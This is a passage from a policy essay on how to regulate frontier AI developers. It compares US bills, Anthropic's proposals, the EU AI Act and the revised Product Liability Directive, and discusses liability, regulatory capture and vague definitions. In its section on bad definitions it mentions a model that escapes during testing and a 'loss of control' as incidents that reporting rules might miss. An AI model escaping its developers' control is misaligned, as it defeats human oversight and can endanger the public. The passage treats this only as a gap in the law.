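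Some critics think these rules would still allow the most dangerous work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for developing it. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. If companies can't build it safely, a 90-day wait would only delay the disaster.

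### Two kinds of law in the European Union

The European Union regulates AI models in advance and separately lets injured people claim compensation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which makes the Act stronger than SB 53.

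The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and other products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or causation, the court can presume either one if the victim shows it is likely. A court also can't reduce the manufacturer's liability because somebody else's act contributed to the damage. That would help European patients after an attack like the one on the hospitals, since the intruder's crime wouldn't excuse the manufacturer for a defective safeguard.

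The hospitals themselves would get much less from the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property that people use only for professional purposes. The hospitals would have to rely on each country's ordinary liability law to recover their $1.2 billion. The Commission proposed another directive to make such claims against AI companies easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The two European laws also reinforce each other. If a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that skips a required safeguard may therefore face both a fine from the Commission and lawsuits that are easier for victims to win.

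| Rule | What it adds | What it leaves in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weil's punitive damages | A charge for catastrophic risk after a smaller accident | Existing damages claims |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Strict liability for catastrophes | All other state-law claims, expressly |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law |
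| Amodei's proposals | Tests, evaluators, a waiting period and a power to block models | Tort liability, even for companies that comply |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction, incident reports and a power to withdraw models | Compensation claims under EU and national law |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software and help with proof | National negligence and contract law |

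### Barriers to entry and capture

New rules can protect large companies from small ones, because an audit that costs $5 million is trivial for Google but might ruin a start-up. The June framework covers only developers that exceed Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Hot Air quotes a critic who objects to the computing threshold because current frontier models use about 100 times as much, but a start-up with 30 employees would still be exempt because it would fall far below both dollar amounts.

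Another Lawfare article reports that start-ups don't believe revenue thresholds spare them in practice. They may be right, because a large customer can demand the same paperwork from every supplier, whatever the law requires. Legislators could check this by asking small developers what they spend on compliance. This objection is stronger against broad rules on ordinary AI products than against tests for biological weapons.

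Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. Hot Air argues that the people qualified to evaluate frontier models mostly belong to the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders, so a law requiring evaluators would give Anthropic influence over its competitors. The pool of experts is certainly small. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's October draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence. It is almost impossible to verify that a payment has had no such effect.

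Anthropic's framework has better safeguards, including pooled funding, a waiting period before evaluators may take jobs with developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. It also suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. Tort law is another safeguard. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one agency, although industries have also lobbied successfully to limit tort claims. A legislature that fears capture should therefore preserve lawsuits as a check on the regulator.

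Hot Air also complains that Amodei's rules would bind only American labs, while Chinese companies are close behind. The European Union's rules apply to any model that a company offers there, wherever it trained the model, and an American law could do the same. Such a law wouldn't cover a model that a Chinese lab kept for its own use. Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips for this reason, but it is uncertain how much they would slow China.

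### Bad definitions

A strict rule can fail because of one vague word. The 60- to 90-day wait would apply to a "significantly" more capable model, so a developer might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. A fixed computing threshold is easier to apply but goes out of date as companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing. Anthropic's framework has an agency review its criteria at least once a year, which is sensible if Congress also gives the agency the power to change them.

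The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that escaped during a test might fall outside that wording if the developer caught it before it caused harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should interpret the duty according to its purpose, as the EU's highest court generally does. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring developers to report escapes and stolen models even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's framework does this for stolen models, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

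### Whether compliance should be a defense

A company that has passed every required test will tell a jury that it was careful. Ordinary negligence law lets the jury disagree, since tests can miss things and a developer may know about a danger that the official standard doesn't cover. The medical device case in which federal approval defeated a patient's lawsuit shows that Congress can take that decision away from the jury with a few words in a statute.

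Anthropic's framework rejects that result more firmly than most companies would. It states that compliance with a federal law should not provide immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a section preserving other claims. Drafters who want to add duties without granting relief can copy this wording.

In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that courts should apportion responsibility "based on fault". Suppose a jury assigned 70 percent of the fault for the hospital attack to the intruder and 30 percent to the developer. If each had to pay only its own share, the hospitals would collect $360 million of their $1.2 billion from the developer and probably nothing from the intruder. In states where the hospitals could now recover the full amount from either wrongdoer, this would give the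 developer relief from existing law. Amodei presents the principle as consistent with existing law, so he may not intend any change, but a statute would have to make that clear.

### Why new duties don't require relief

A developer can take on new duties, such as testing its model, reporting an accident or admitting an evaluator, while patients keep their right to sue. California enacted SB 53 without a liability shield. A statute that limited the pace of development would even remove most of the need for an antitrust waiver. Still, companies often present relief as a condition of accepting new duties, and legislators may have to grant it to get enough votes.

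A company has a fair complaint if one law punishes it for doing what another requires. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in a model that hospitals use, and the quickest repair requires help from a newer model that is still in its 60-day waiting period. If the developer waits, patients hurt by the delay might sue. Amodei's likely exception for safety work would let the developer make the repair. The European directive deals with a similar conflict by excusing a manufacturer whose product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. The manufacturer remains liable for other defects.
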